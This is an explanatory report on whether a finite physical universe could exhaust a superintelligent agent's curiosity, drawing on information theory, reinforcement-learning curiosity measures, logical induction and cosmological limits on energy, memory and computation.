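# Whether a finite physical universe could exhaust a superintelligent agent's curiosity

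## What it would mean to run out of things to be curious about

An agent that values discovery might live so long, and learn so well, that it had nothing left to be curious about. Whether this could happen depends partly on physics, which limits the energy and memory an agent can use. It also depends on whether the agent could ever run out of laws of nature, mathematical truths and interesting problems to discover. Physicists have studied the physical limits since at least the late 1970s, when Freeman Dyson calculated in *Time without end* (1979) how life and thought might continue forever in an expanding universe. Other writers came to the question later, through a debate about who should inherit the future.

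That debate is about whether humanity could rightly give way to artificial minds if they were good enough. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on how to create a "Worthy Successor". In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the essayist Scott Alexander lists curiosity among the things that would make him more willing to accept such successors, along with consciousness, separate individuals, art, science and philosophy. He adds that pursuing any goal would involve some science. Even a machine that wants only paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip factories.

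*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how likely humans would be to recognise AI successors as valuable. It gives a 90 percent chance that the successors would get bored and a 90 percent chance that they would keep actively learning, then multiplies these by the chances of four other traits, such as consciousness and care for one another. The product is a first estimate of about 46 percent, which the essay then lowers to a third. Multiplying the chances treats the traits as independent, which is doubtful for boredom and active learning because the essay suggests that one mechanism may produce both. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, uses "boredom" to mean a standing preference for activities that teach something new. He ranks it with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the expected value of the future.

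If the successors do love discovery, that might make their future worthwhile for good, or only until discovery stopped. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber touches on the second possibility in passing. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he predicts that AIs which invent their own goals will spread through the reachable universe, with humans playing no significant role, and that some of them will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". If understanding life can end an interest in it, understanding might also end an interest in everything else.

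### Curiosity and superintelligence

Curiosity here means wanting to find something out for its own sake. An agent that seeks information only as a means to something else is not curious in this sense.

The definition follows Haziza (2022), who analyses curiosity in *Curious to Know* as an intrinsic desire to come to know. "Intrinsic" excludes wanting to know something only for a practical purpose. Someone who needs medicine and wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open need not be curious, nor need someone whose boss has sent him to count the stairs in a building. "Come to know" excludes the wish to keep knowledge one already has. Haziza also allows that other desires may outweigh curiosity. Someone who learns that seeing inside a box will kill her can leave it shut and still be curious about what is in it. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Values*, quotes the philosopher Alvin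 Goldman making much the same distinction between interest in information that comes from curiosity and interest that comes from practical concerns.

Some philosophers, including Jane Friedman and Peter Carruthers, reply that curiosity is an attitude towards a question, not a desire about one's own knowledge, because many animals seem curious without being able to think about what they know. The dispute matters little here, because on either account curiosity about a question normally ends when the answer arrives. It sounds incoherent to say "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won". Each discovery therefore ends curiosity about one question. It may also raise new questions, and whether curiosity can be exhausted depends on whether discoveries always do so.

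In this report, a superintelligent agent is one that reasons, experiments and invents far better than the best humans in every field. It may be a single machine or a civilisation whose members pool what they learn. It is still bound by the laws of physics and the limits of computability.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a chapter on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, never repeating one, until the expected gain from another trial became negligible. Then it would turn the remaining galaxies into its favourite cheesecake and eat that until the end of time. This agent was never curious, so it hasn't exhausted its curiosity when it stops exploring. Exhaustion is a problem only for an agent that would still want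 to know things after the knowledge had stopped being useful to it.

### What is finite in a finite universe

"Finite" can describe space, the matter and energy an agent can reach, the agent's memory, or the time it has to think. A limit on one of these does not necessarily limit the others.

If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, every observer has a cosmological horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach the observer or be reached by them. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman put this distance at roughly 18 billion light years. They argue that a civilisation inside such a horizon can draw on only a finite amount of energy and information, even if the universe outside has infinite volume. An agent's memory would also be finite, because it would have to be built from a finite number of particles.

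A universe could last forever without anyone in it being able to think forever, because thinking uses energy. Krauss and Starkman conclude that the total conscious lifetime of any civilisation is finite even if the expansion never ends. The physicist David Deutsch, quoted in Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), describes the reverse case, a class of models in which the universe collapses in a big crunch. Space and time are both finite in these models, yet the memory, the energy supply and the number of possible computing steps are unlimited. The models show that a finite universe does not necessarily limit how much an agent can think, though the observed acceleration of the universe's expansion is evidence that we don't live in one of them.

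The limits that matter most for curiosity are therefore how much matter and energy an agent can reach and how much memory it can build from them. How long it could think with those resources is a separate question.

### The exhaustion argument

The case for an eventual end to curiosity draws its parts from different writers. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The agent can reach only finite resources.
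2. Finite resources allow only finitely many distinct discoveries.
3. The agent lasts long enough to make them all.
4. Neither mathematics nor problems of the agent's own invention add an unlimited supply of further discoveries.

Therefore the agent's curiosity ends in stasis, a lasting condition in which the agent continues to exist and learns nothing new.

Krauss and Starkman argue for the first premise at length and for something close to the second. They say that an agent with a finite supply of information can perform only a finite number of distinct computations. Deutsch, by contrast, holds that knowledge has no bounds and that every problem can be solved, as the science journalist John Horgan (2026) reports in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* Dyson, too, hoped that physics would prove as inexhaustible as the logician Kurt Gödel had shown mathematics to be.

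The second premise depends more than it may seem on what counts as "distinct." Yudkowsky points out that replaying a video game level with the pixels in slightly different shades is still playing the same level. If an agent counted every new shade as a discovery, its total would be enormous. The total would be far smaller, and the agent would get through it sooner, if each discovery had to teach a new insight.

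The fourth premise, about mathematics and invented problems, deserves to be stated separately, even though a finite memory can hold only finitely many theorems, just as it can hold only finitely many facts about stars. *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, a short posting by the computer scientist John McCarthy (2004), shows why using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule devised by the mathematician John Conway. Patterns on the grid can act as general-purpose computers and copy themselves, so the grid could in principle contain physicists. Those physicists might one day guess the grid's rule, which would complete their fundamental physics, but their mathematics could be the same as ours, and so inexhaustible.

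Someone could accept that an agent would run out of things to learn about the physical world and still deny that its curiosity has to end. The agent could turn to mathematics. It could also keep inventing problems, as long as there are always more that are neither trivial nor impossible for it and that teach it something new. Yudkowsky calls the set of such problems for a given mind Fun Space.

### Four endings

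The exhaustion argument leaves open how the agent comes to learn nothing new, and people who fear an end to curiosity often have different endings in mind. An example helps distinguish them. A reader lives alone in a library of 1,000 books. She wants to find out whatever she can, reads one book a day, and receives no new ones.

*Completion* is the ending in which the agent has answered every question it could ask. The reader finishes the last book on day 1,000, and the books have answered everything she is able to wonder about. Writers who worry about this ending tend to treat the unknown as a stock that discovery uses up. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman fears that machines will leave human discoverers nothing to find. He calls worthwhile discoveries a scarce resource, since nobody can be the first to see a territory that someone has already seen. In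 an interview with Johnathan Bi, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that ignorance itself might become scarce, and that people might save some of it for special occasions, like a rare champagne. Rationing of that kind would postpone completion without adding anything new to discover.

*Saturation* is the ending in which questions remain but none of them interests the agent. By day 400 the reader has read everything in the library except 600 volumes of old railway timetables. She could find out by tomorrow evening when the first train left on some morning in 1911, but she has no wish to. A *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* raises the same possibility for someone who lives a billion years and might exhaust all possible art. Bostrom is unsure whether that would happen. He suggests that such a person could adjust the standard of what counts as interesting and so learn to notice ever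 finer differences, much as the reader could be taught to enjoy timetables. The review extends this idea to the truths of science.

*Repetition* is the ending in which the agent keeps thinking but only has thoughts it has had before. Suppose a reader remembers only the last fifty books she read. When she finishes the library, she excitedly starts again, because she has forgotten the first books. She may still have a few new thoughts the second time through, since she now opens the first book remembering the last fifty. The third time through, she opens every book in exactly the same state as the second time, and she may never notice. Learning "nothing new" therefore has to mean learning nothing new over the agent's whole history. Otherwise, an agent with a bad enough memory would count as making discoveries forever.

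*Termination* is the ending in which energy or working memory runs out while interesting questions remain. For example, a reader has enough lamp oil for 600 nights. When the oil runs out, she has just finished a book she loved and still has 400 others to read.

Completion, saturation and repetition all lead to stasis. Termination does not, because the agent stops before its curiosity does.

Horgan imagines an ending that is harder to classify. His godlike computer at the end of time asks why anything exists at all, finds that no mind can answer the question, and goes mad. He offers this as a guess, based on a drug trip in 1981. The ending is neither completion nor saturation, because a question remains and it interests the machine very much. The machine has reached repetition if it keeps going over the same failed answers, or saturation if it stops caring. As long as it learns something from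 each failure, it is not yet in stasis.

The library example also shows a tension between the exhaustion argument's premise that finite resources allow only finitely many discoveries and its premise that the agent lasts long enough to make them all. A reader with 1,000 books and oil for 600 nights runs out of oil before finishing the books. A defender of the argument needs resources to be scarce enough to limit the number of discoveries but plentiful enough for the agent to make every one.

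Even if there are only finitely many things to discover, an agent may never finish discovering them. A memory of only 300 bits has 2<sup>300</sup> possible states, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A machine that visited a billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>73</sup> years to visit them all. Most of those states would record no discovery, so 2<sup>300</sup> is only an upper limit on the number of discoveries the memory could record.

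Krauss and Starkman describe both repetition and termination. They first consider an agent that uses reversible computation, which erases nothing and so can in principle use arbitrarily little energy per step. Under favourable assumptions, such an agent might perform infinitely many computations on a finite store of energy. Only finitely many of them would be distinct, so the agent would be left with "eternal reshuffling of the same data". They doubt that any conscious agent could live this way, because observing the world and clearing a full memory both use energy. On their view, then, thinking must stop after a finite number of steps. If interesting questions remain at that point, the agent terminates without reaching the stasis predicted in the exhaustion argument.

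## Whether a learning agent's curiosity must fade as it learns

To build a curious agent, a researcher has to define curiosity as a number for the agent to maximize. In a finite world, whether curiosity must fade depends largely on which number the researcher picks. Some must shrink as the agent learns, while another can stay high forever in an agent that learns nothing.

### Information gain

The measure with the most developed theory is information gain, the drop in an agent's uncertainty, in bits, that an observation brings about. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the entropy of the agent's belief before the observation minus the entropy afterwards. To compute an entropy, take a fixed list of hypotheses about how the world works, exactly one of them true, and write p(h) for the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis h. Then

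H = Σ p(h) log<sub>2</sub>(1/p(h)),

where the sum runs over the whole list. H is zero when the agent is certain of one hypothesis. For N equally likely hypotheses it is log<sub>2</sub> N, the largest value that a list of that length allows.

A short derivation limits how much the agent can expect to learn about the list.

1. Call the agent's starting entropy H<sub>0</sub>, and call H<sub>1</sub> the entropy it expects to have after one experiment, averaged over the possible results. Its expected gain is H<sub>0</sub> − H<sub>1</sub>.
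2. This gain can't be negative. The average of the beliefs the agent might hold afterwards equals the belief it holds now, and the entropy of an average is never smaller than the average of the entropies.
3. Over T experiments the expected gains add up to (H<sub>0</sub> − H<sub>1</sub>) + (H<sub>1</sub> − H<sub>2</sub>) + … + (H<sub>T−1</sub> − H<sub>T</sub>). Every term in the middle cancels, which leaves H<sub>0</sub> − H<sub>T</sub>.
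4. Entropy is never negative, so the total is at most H<sub>0</sub>, however many experiments the agent runs.

Suppose there are 1,024 candidate laws of nature, all equally likely. Since 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>, the agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. An error-free yes/no experiment that splits the candidates in half yields 1 bit and leaves 512, and the next leaves 256. After ten such experiments one law remains, and the agent can learn nothing more about the law from an eleventh.

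If the agent's instrument instead reads wrongly 11 percent of the time, each reading yields at most about half a bit, and less as the agent grows surer. After twenty readings the agent still has some doubt, and no number of further readings will remove it entirely. The noise makes the learning take longer but doesn't increase the expected total, which approaches 10 bits and never exceeds it.

A single result can leave the agent more uncertain than before, even when the expected gain is positive. Suppose the agent gives half its belief to one favourite law and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,023. Its entropy is about 6 bits. If the favourite passes a decisive test, the entropy falls to zero. If it fails, the agent is left with 1,023 equally likely laws and the entropy rises to almost 10 bits. The agent considers these outcomes equally likely, so the average entropy after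 the test is about 5 bits, and the expected gain is about 1 bit.

Many researchers avoid negative gains by using relative entropy, which measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one. By that measure the test yields 1 bit whichever way it comes out. The two measures always agree on average. In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) prove that gains in relative entropy add up in expectation, but in their simulation of a single history they don't. Over 1,000 samples, the sum of the one-step gains climbs steadily while the distance from the starting belief goes up and down.

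The bound holds only if the starting entropy is finite. Sun and colleagues give a simple case in which it isn't, a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1. The expected information gain from T flips grows without limit, but only like the logarithm of T, so each further bit takes about four times as many flips as the one before. A million flips yield roughly 9 bits and a trillion roughly 19. Those later flips give the agent only a few more binary digits of the bias, and an agent with finite memory would eventually run out of room to store them.

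Their more extreme example is a casino where new slot machines keep appearing, each with more possible outcomes than the last. If the machines appear fast enough, the agent's expected gain grows without limit, even when the agent discounts the future. They conclude that the "total information content" of the environment, or the speed at which it grows, must have a limit. A finite universe would have such a limit if the matter within reach can take only finitely many distinguishable arrangements. The limit could still be enormous. A list of every possible arrangement of the matter in a galaxy would carry vastly more entropy than a list of candidate laws, which might carry 10 bits.

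An agent may also stop learning before it reaches the bound. If the 1,024 laws came in pairs that made the same predictions for every experiment the agent could run, it would gain 9 bits but never the tenth. It would then be much like Horgan's godlike computer, with one question that it cares about and can't answer.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an ideal agent whose only goal is to explore its world entirely. It prefers actions whose results it finds hardest to predict. This works in a world without chance, because any uncertainty about the next observation is uncertainty about which world the agent is in. Orseau proved that, for a class of planning horizons, the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run.

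This agent can fail when its environment contains randomness. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", since it can mistake noise for information. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixes this with an agent that maximises the information it expects to gain about which world it is in, where the candidate worlds may include random events. Once this second agent is convinced that a screen shows pure noise, all the hypotheses it still believes give the same odds for the next frame, so watching the frame can't help it choose between them.

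Orseau and colleagues prove that their knowledge-seeking agent learns the true world well enough to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. They also prove that it avoids inescapable traps, since it sees no value in a place with nothing to learn. An agent that only wanted to predict well might enter such a trap, because every observation there could be the same whatever it did, which would make its predictions perfect. Orseau says in the interview that an agent can't fake knowledge as it might fake a reward, because it already knows whatever it plants in its surroundings.

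Whether such an agent's curiosity must fade depends on the entropy of its starting belief. The ideal version of the agent considers every world that a computer program could generate, an infinite list, and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. The usual weight is 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the world's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. With these weights, the starting belief has infinite entropy, so the derivation above sets no limit.

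Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, therefore use weights proportional to 2<sup>−K(1+ε)</sup>, where ε can be any positive number, however small. These weights shrink slightly faster and have finite entropy. Their agent collects rewards but interrupts this with "expeditions", which are sequences of exploratory actions. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take each step of it. They prove that the agent's probability of exploring goes to zero over time, because a belief with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. The proof mainly uses the same cancelling sum, applied to expeditions of every length. It assumes that the true world is on the agent's list. Its guarantee is also weaker if the agent initially gave the true world a low probability, so such an agent may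 explore for a very long time before exploration becomes rare.

Curiosity can fade without ever stopping. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent which explores with probability 1/t at time t still explores infinitely often, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The theorem is therefore compatible with an agent that sets out on expeditions forever but expects to gain less and less from them. Such an agent ends in saturation if it loses interest whenever the expected gain falls below some minimum. With no minimum, it keeps approaching completion, at least for the questions on its list, but may never reach it.

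The cheesecake-loving superintelligence would also explore less and less, but only because new recipes no longer led to better cheesecake, and it might stop with most of physics unknown. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe explores less only when it expects to learn little from any expedition.

### Solomonoff's bound

The bound on information gain holds only on average over all the worlds the agent thinks possible, but the agent lives in just one of them, perhaps one it considered very unlikely. The theory of induction developed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff provides a guarantee for each world separately.

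Solomonoff's ideal predictor weights every computable law by 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that law, and predicts with the resulting mixture. The mixture gives any history of observations at least 2<sup>−K</sup> times the probability that the true law gives it, where K is the true law's K. If surprise at an observation means log<sub>2</sub>(1/probability), then over the whole future the predictor's total surprise can exceed that of someone who knew the law from the start by at most K bits, up to a constant.

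In a world without chance, someone who knows the law is never surprised, so K limits the learner's total surprise, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains. For worlds with chance, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives Solomonoff's result that the expected sum, over all time, of the squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities is less than K ln 2 plus a constant.

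If the shortest program for a world is 1,000 bits long, the ideal predictor's total excess surprise will be at most about 1,000 bits, however long it watches. The same reasoning applied to the 1,024 equally weighted laws gives log<sub>2</sub> 1,024, which is again 10 bits. The expected gain over all computable worlds can be infinite even though the total in each world is finite, because the average covers every such world and their complexity has no upper limit.

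K has to cover everything that generates the agent's observations, which may be far more than the equations of physics. If the world is deterministic and starts in a complicated state, the program must contain that state.

The guarantee also may not carry over to a real machine, which could only approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even a very close approximation can predict very badly. The proof alters the predictor's output only after histories to which the mixture assigns very low probability, so the alteration is tiny on average. But in one world those histories are certain to occur, and the total squared error there can grow exponentially with K, whereas Solomonoff's bound grows only in proportion to K. The proof constructs this worst case deliberately, but it means that a real agent could be surprised far more often than the ideal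 one, even if its world holds no more to discover.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a different measure, designed for agents with limited computing power. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Each time it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved. By this measure, discovering Newton's law of gravity brings a large reward, because a short formula compresses countless observations of falling objects. Discovering Einstein's theory brings another, because it accounts for observations that Newton's law predicts incorrectly.

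On this account, interest is the rate at which data become more compressible to a particular observer. An agent gets bored in a dark room because it can already predict everything it will see, and in front of white noise because it can't learn to predict anything. A song holds a listener's interest while it contains an unfamiliar pattern that the listener knows enough to pick up. Yudkowsky has nearly the same idea in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he describes what is novel as "something with a learnable element not yet covered by previous insights". The account also explains why Schmidhuber expects AIs to stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it, when they would have nothing more to compress.

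The total reward from a fixed record is limited. If a record is a million bits long and its shortest description takes 1,000 bits, the agent can save at most 999,000 bits by compressing it. After that, studying the record further brings no more reward.

If the record keeps growing, the result depends on the new data. If one short program generates the entire stream and the agent finds it, the agent can predict each new observation, and progress ends although the data continue. Total progress has no fixed limit if the stream keeps introducing new kinds of pattern, or if the agent's methods only ever uncover part of the pattern at a time. The same law also saves more bits when the agent finds it later, with a longer record, so a large reward does not prove that the discovery was large.

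Finite memory also limits what an agent can record. Schmidhuber estimates that half of a human brain's synapses could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 10<sup>5</sup> bits per second, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits in total. An agent that lived long enough would fill any finite memory and have to delete something. If it forgot a pattern and found it again, it would be rewarded twice for the same discovery, though the second time it would learn nothing it hadn't once known. It might end up repeating old discoveries.

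Two details of the proposal make stasis harder to reach, or at least harder to recognise. Schmidhuber's agent ignores a pattern when finding it would take more effort than finding others, so harder patterns become attractive once it has found the easier ones. No general method finds the shortest program for any given set of data, so an agent that has stopped making progress can't in general tell whether it has found every pattern or missed one.

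### The noisy screen

In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious agents for prediction errors. This assumed that an agent's predictions would improve wherever they were bad. By 1991 he had pointed out that the assumption fails for noise, where an agent can always find large errors but never reduce them. He switched to rewarding the predictor's improvement.

But prediction error is easy to compute, and other researchers kept using it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the worry by placing a television in a simulated maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long enough runs.

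Later attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that agents that counted their visits to each state, and so lost interest in familiar ones, reliably ignored the screen in small grid worlds. But counting isn't feasible in worlds with very many states. A popular alternative, random network distillation, rewards an agent for observations on which it can't yet predict the output of a fixed, random neural network. Its supporters claimed that it avoided the trap, but *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch at any time, and found that the screen still attracted the agent more than anything else. An improved version that rewards only novel kinds of surprise also gave the screen its highest rewards, yet did slightly better than an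 agent with no curiosity reward (0.9 against 0.85). *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration near such screens an open problem. It proposes a new way of rewarding learning progress, the remedy Schmidhuber proposed in 1991.

In a finite universe, an agent with a prediction-error reward could keep its measured curiosity high for as long as it could power a source of noise, without learning any new regularity. One could object that it does learn what each frame of noise looked like. By Haziza's definition, an agent that wanted to know this for its own sake would be curious, and each new frame would answer a new question. The disagreement is over what counts as a discovery, as it was with the video game whose pixels change shade. If any new fact counts, noise can delay stasis for as long as the frames keep differing and the agent can remember them, but if a discovery has to provide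 a reusable insight, the agent was in stasis from the start.

### Mathematics lies outside the bound

Solomonoff's predictor and the knowledge-seeking agents know at once everything that follows from each of their hypotheses, which no physical agent could. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a program can approach the behaviour of a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agent by improving on its preliminary answers, but nobody can know when an answer has come close.

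The assumption limits what the bound on information gain covers. An ideal agent assigns a probability of 1 to the correct billionth digit of pi before it makes any observations, so its entropy about the digit is zero and it has no information to gain. An agent that has never computed the digit and considers all ten possibilities equally likely has log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, bits of uncertainty. Schmidhuber makes the related point that pi's digits look random to any simple statistical learner, although a very short program produces them all. The ideal agent starts with that program among its hypotheses, while a limited agent has to discover it.

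The bound therefore applies to facts about the world, not mathematics. An agent could learn its world's law completely and still have theorems to prove. Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for an agent's doubt about statements whose truth is fixed but which it hasn't worked out. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) quotes Paul Christiano's remark that any realistic agent is uncertain about "the logically necessary consequences of its beliefs". The test uses a sequence of numbers too large to write out. For each number, the agent must say how likely it is that the first digit is a 1. Each digit is fixed, but first digits in such sequences seem to follow Benford's law, by which about 30 percent of them are 1s. A sensible agent that can't calculate the digit should settle on 30 percent.

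*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and refines these probabilities over time. It treats each statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, with the agent's current probability as the price. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices. If the algorithm kept pricing the Benford statements at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them all and paying out on only the roughly 30 percent that are true, so the prices have to move towards 30 cents.

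Such an agent can learn mathematical patterns before it can prove them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process", which is the procedure that supplies them with proofs. A finished proof or calculation can still remove doubt, much as an experiment does.

The derivation that limited what an agent could learn about 1,024 laws doesn't apply to this agent. The derivation started from a finite entropy, but a formal language contains infinitely many statements, and the agent is always unsure of infinitely many of them. The agent can never settle some of these by proof because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent, effectively listed set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. The derivation also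 required the agent's present belief to equal the average of its possible later beliefs. A logical inductor's probabilities become fully consistent only in the limit, so its belief before a calculation may not equal the average of the beliefs it could hold afterward.

An agent with a finite memory could store probabilities for only finitely many statements at once, and many of those might bore it. Computing each new digit of pi would give it about 3.3 bits of information, but an agent that had lost interest in digits could leave the rest uncomputed and run out of things it was curious about.

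## How much energy and information one agent could ever reach

The first premise of the exhaustion argument is that an agent can reach only finite resources. The best evidence for this is the way the universe is expanding.

### The cosmological horizon

In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which makes up about 70 percent of the energy in the universe. In the simplest theory, dark energy is a cosmological constant, so every cubic metre of empty space always contains the same amount of it. Because matter thins out as space expands, dark energy comes to dominate. Distances between galaxies then grow in proportion to e<sup>Ht</sup>, where t is time and H is a constant rate of expansion.

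At that stage a galaxy at distance d recedes at a speed of Hd, which reaches the speed of light, c, at a distance of c/H. This distance is the cosmological horizon, and light that sets out towards an observer from beyond it never arrives. In 1999 Krauss and Starkman put the horizon 18 billion light years away. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, a review of the evidence on dark energy, expect H to settle at about 59 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light years of distance, which puts the horizon about 17 billion light years away.

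An agent can't extend its horizon by sending out explorers. An explorer that travels far enough will see galaxies that the agent at home never will, but its reports about them can't get back. A civilisation that spread that widely would break up into separate agents, each with its own horizon and its own finite stock of matter.

### The loss of distant galaxies

As a galaxy nears the horizon, its signals arrive further and further apart, the wavelength of its light grows, and it becomes exponentially fainter.

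Krauss and Starkman estimate that the expansion will carry every galaxy outside the local supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, to the horizon within about 150 billion years. They assume that gravity holds the supercluster together out to about 30 million light years. The horizon is roughly 5,000 times farther away, so a galaxy at the supercluster's edge reaches it once distances have grown 5,000-fold, and solving e<sup>Ht</sup> = 5,000 gives the 150 billion years. By then the expansion will have stretched the light from everything outside the supercluster by at least the same factor, and every further 150 billion years will multiply the stretch by 5,000 again. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from outside will have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide, and no detector could register them.

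Gravity may hold together a region much smaller than the supercluster, but this hardly changes the timetable. The time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distances, so a region a tenth as wide would add only about 40 billion years to the first step.

The agent could keep studying its old records, but it would get no new evidence about anything outside its own group of galaxies. If it had not examined a distant galaxy in time, it would never find out what was there. It would run out of new things to observe sooner, but it would also find it harder to complete its inquiry, because it would have questions that no observation could answer.

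### Collecting energy in an ever-expanding universe

If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, an agent can never collect more energy than its horizon contains. Krauss and Starkman argue that the energy it could collect would be finite even if dark energy faded and the expansion slowed, as long as the expansion never reversed.

The argument starts from how fast each form of energy thins out as the universe expands. When distances double, the density of matter falls by a factor of 2<sup>3</sup>. The density of radiation falls by a factor of 2<sup>4</sup>, because the expansion also stretches its wavelength. In general, density falls as a<sup>−n</sup>, where a is the factor by which distances have grown, and n is 0 for a cosmological constant. If the dominant form of energy has an n below 2, the expansion accelerates and there is a horizon. If n is 2 or more, an infinite amount of energy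 may eventually come within reach of light signals, but the agent would still have to collect it while it was thinning out.

Suppose the agent turns all the energy it recovers into more collecting machines. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the total energy recovered stays finite unless the volume each kilogram of machinery can clear per second grows at least in proportion to time. They then look for an energy source that would allow this.

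An agent gathering matter from ever greater distances has to pull it in, and gravity is the best force available. But any object's gravity overcomes the expansion of the universe only within a limited region. A flat universe dominated by matter is a partial exception, because gravity there can keep assembling larger structures. If this growth stops at some size, the agent has only a finite amount of energy within reach; otherwise, the structures eventually collapse into black holes with the agent inside.

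Krauss and Starkman consider a radiation collector as effective as a black hole, whose capture area grows with the square of its mass. Such a collector would still gather only a finite amount of radiation unless it began with around 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy that may survive from the early universe. They lengthen as space expands, so their density falls only as a<sup>−2</sup>. An agent could extract energy from a string by creating pairs of small black holes that consume it. But such pairs would also form spontaneously, and in the long run they would consume the string exponentially fast, while the length of string within view would grow much more slowly, so the agent would again get only a finite amount of energy.

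Krauss and Starkman add that information runs out in the same way, because the universe's entropy thins out as fast as its matter does. They stress that the finite supply is still very large. It could support living things with metabolisms like ours for more than 10<sup>50</sup> years.

This argument is less secure than the one based on the horizon. Nothing can travel faster than light, so no method can collect energy or information from beyond a horizon. If there is no horizon, Krauss and Starkman have to rule out methods one at a time, and a superintelligent agent might think of one they didn't consider.

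### How much an agent could store

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on the information that any object can hold. For an object of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the Bekenstein bound is

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. A computer with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of 10 centimetres could therefore hold at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits.

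Black holes reach this limit exactly, and their capacity is proportional to their surface area. Physicists apply the same rule to the cosmological horizon, which gives

I = πR<sup>2</sup> / (ℓ<sup>2</sup> ln 2) bits,

where R is now the distance to the horizon and ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres. With a horizon 17 billion light years away, the result is about 4 × 10<sup>122</sup> bits. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* reports an equivalent formula from the physicist Raphael Bousso, who interprets the result as the most information that any one experiment could have access to.

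This is a ceiling on everything inside the horizon at one time, including whatever information gravity can hold. A usable memory would be far smaller. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates that all the matter and energy in the visible universe could register about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, and only if every property of every particle stored something. Including gravity raises his figure to about 10<sup>120</sup> bits. This is about 400 times smaller than the figure for the horizon, but most of the gap comes from rounding. His formula is (t/t<sub>P</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, where t is the age of the universe and t<sub>P</sub> is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, which gives about 6 × 10<sup>121</sup> for an age of 13.8 billion years. Lloyd warns that any figure including gravity is provisional until physicists have a full quantum theory of gravity.

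An agent might also be unable to read everything it had stored. According to *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, a classical computer could search only about 10<sup>61</sup> bits under a crude model. If the memory were much larger, most of it would recede beyond the horizon before the computer finished searching.

### How much an agent could compute

Energy also limits how fast a system can compute. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations, such as bit flips, per second. Lloyd calculates from this limit that all the matter in the visible universe can have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations over the universe's whole history. By his deliberately high estimate, all the computers built by about 2001 had performed about 10<sup>31</sup>.

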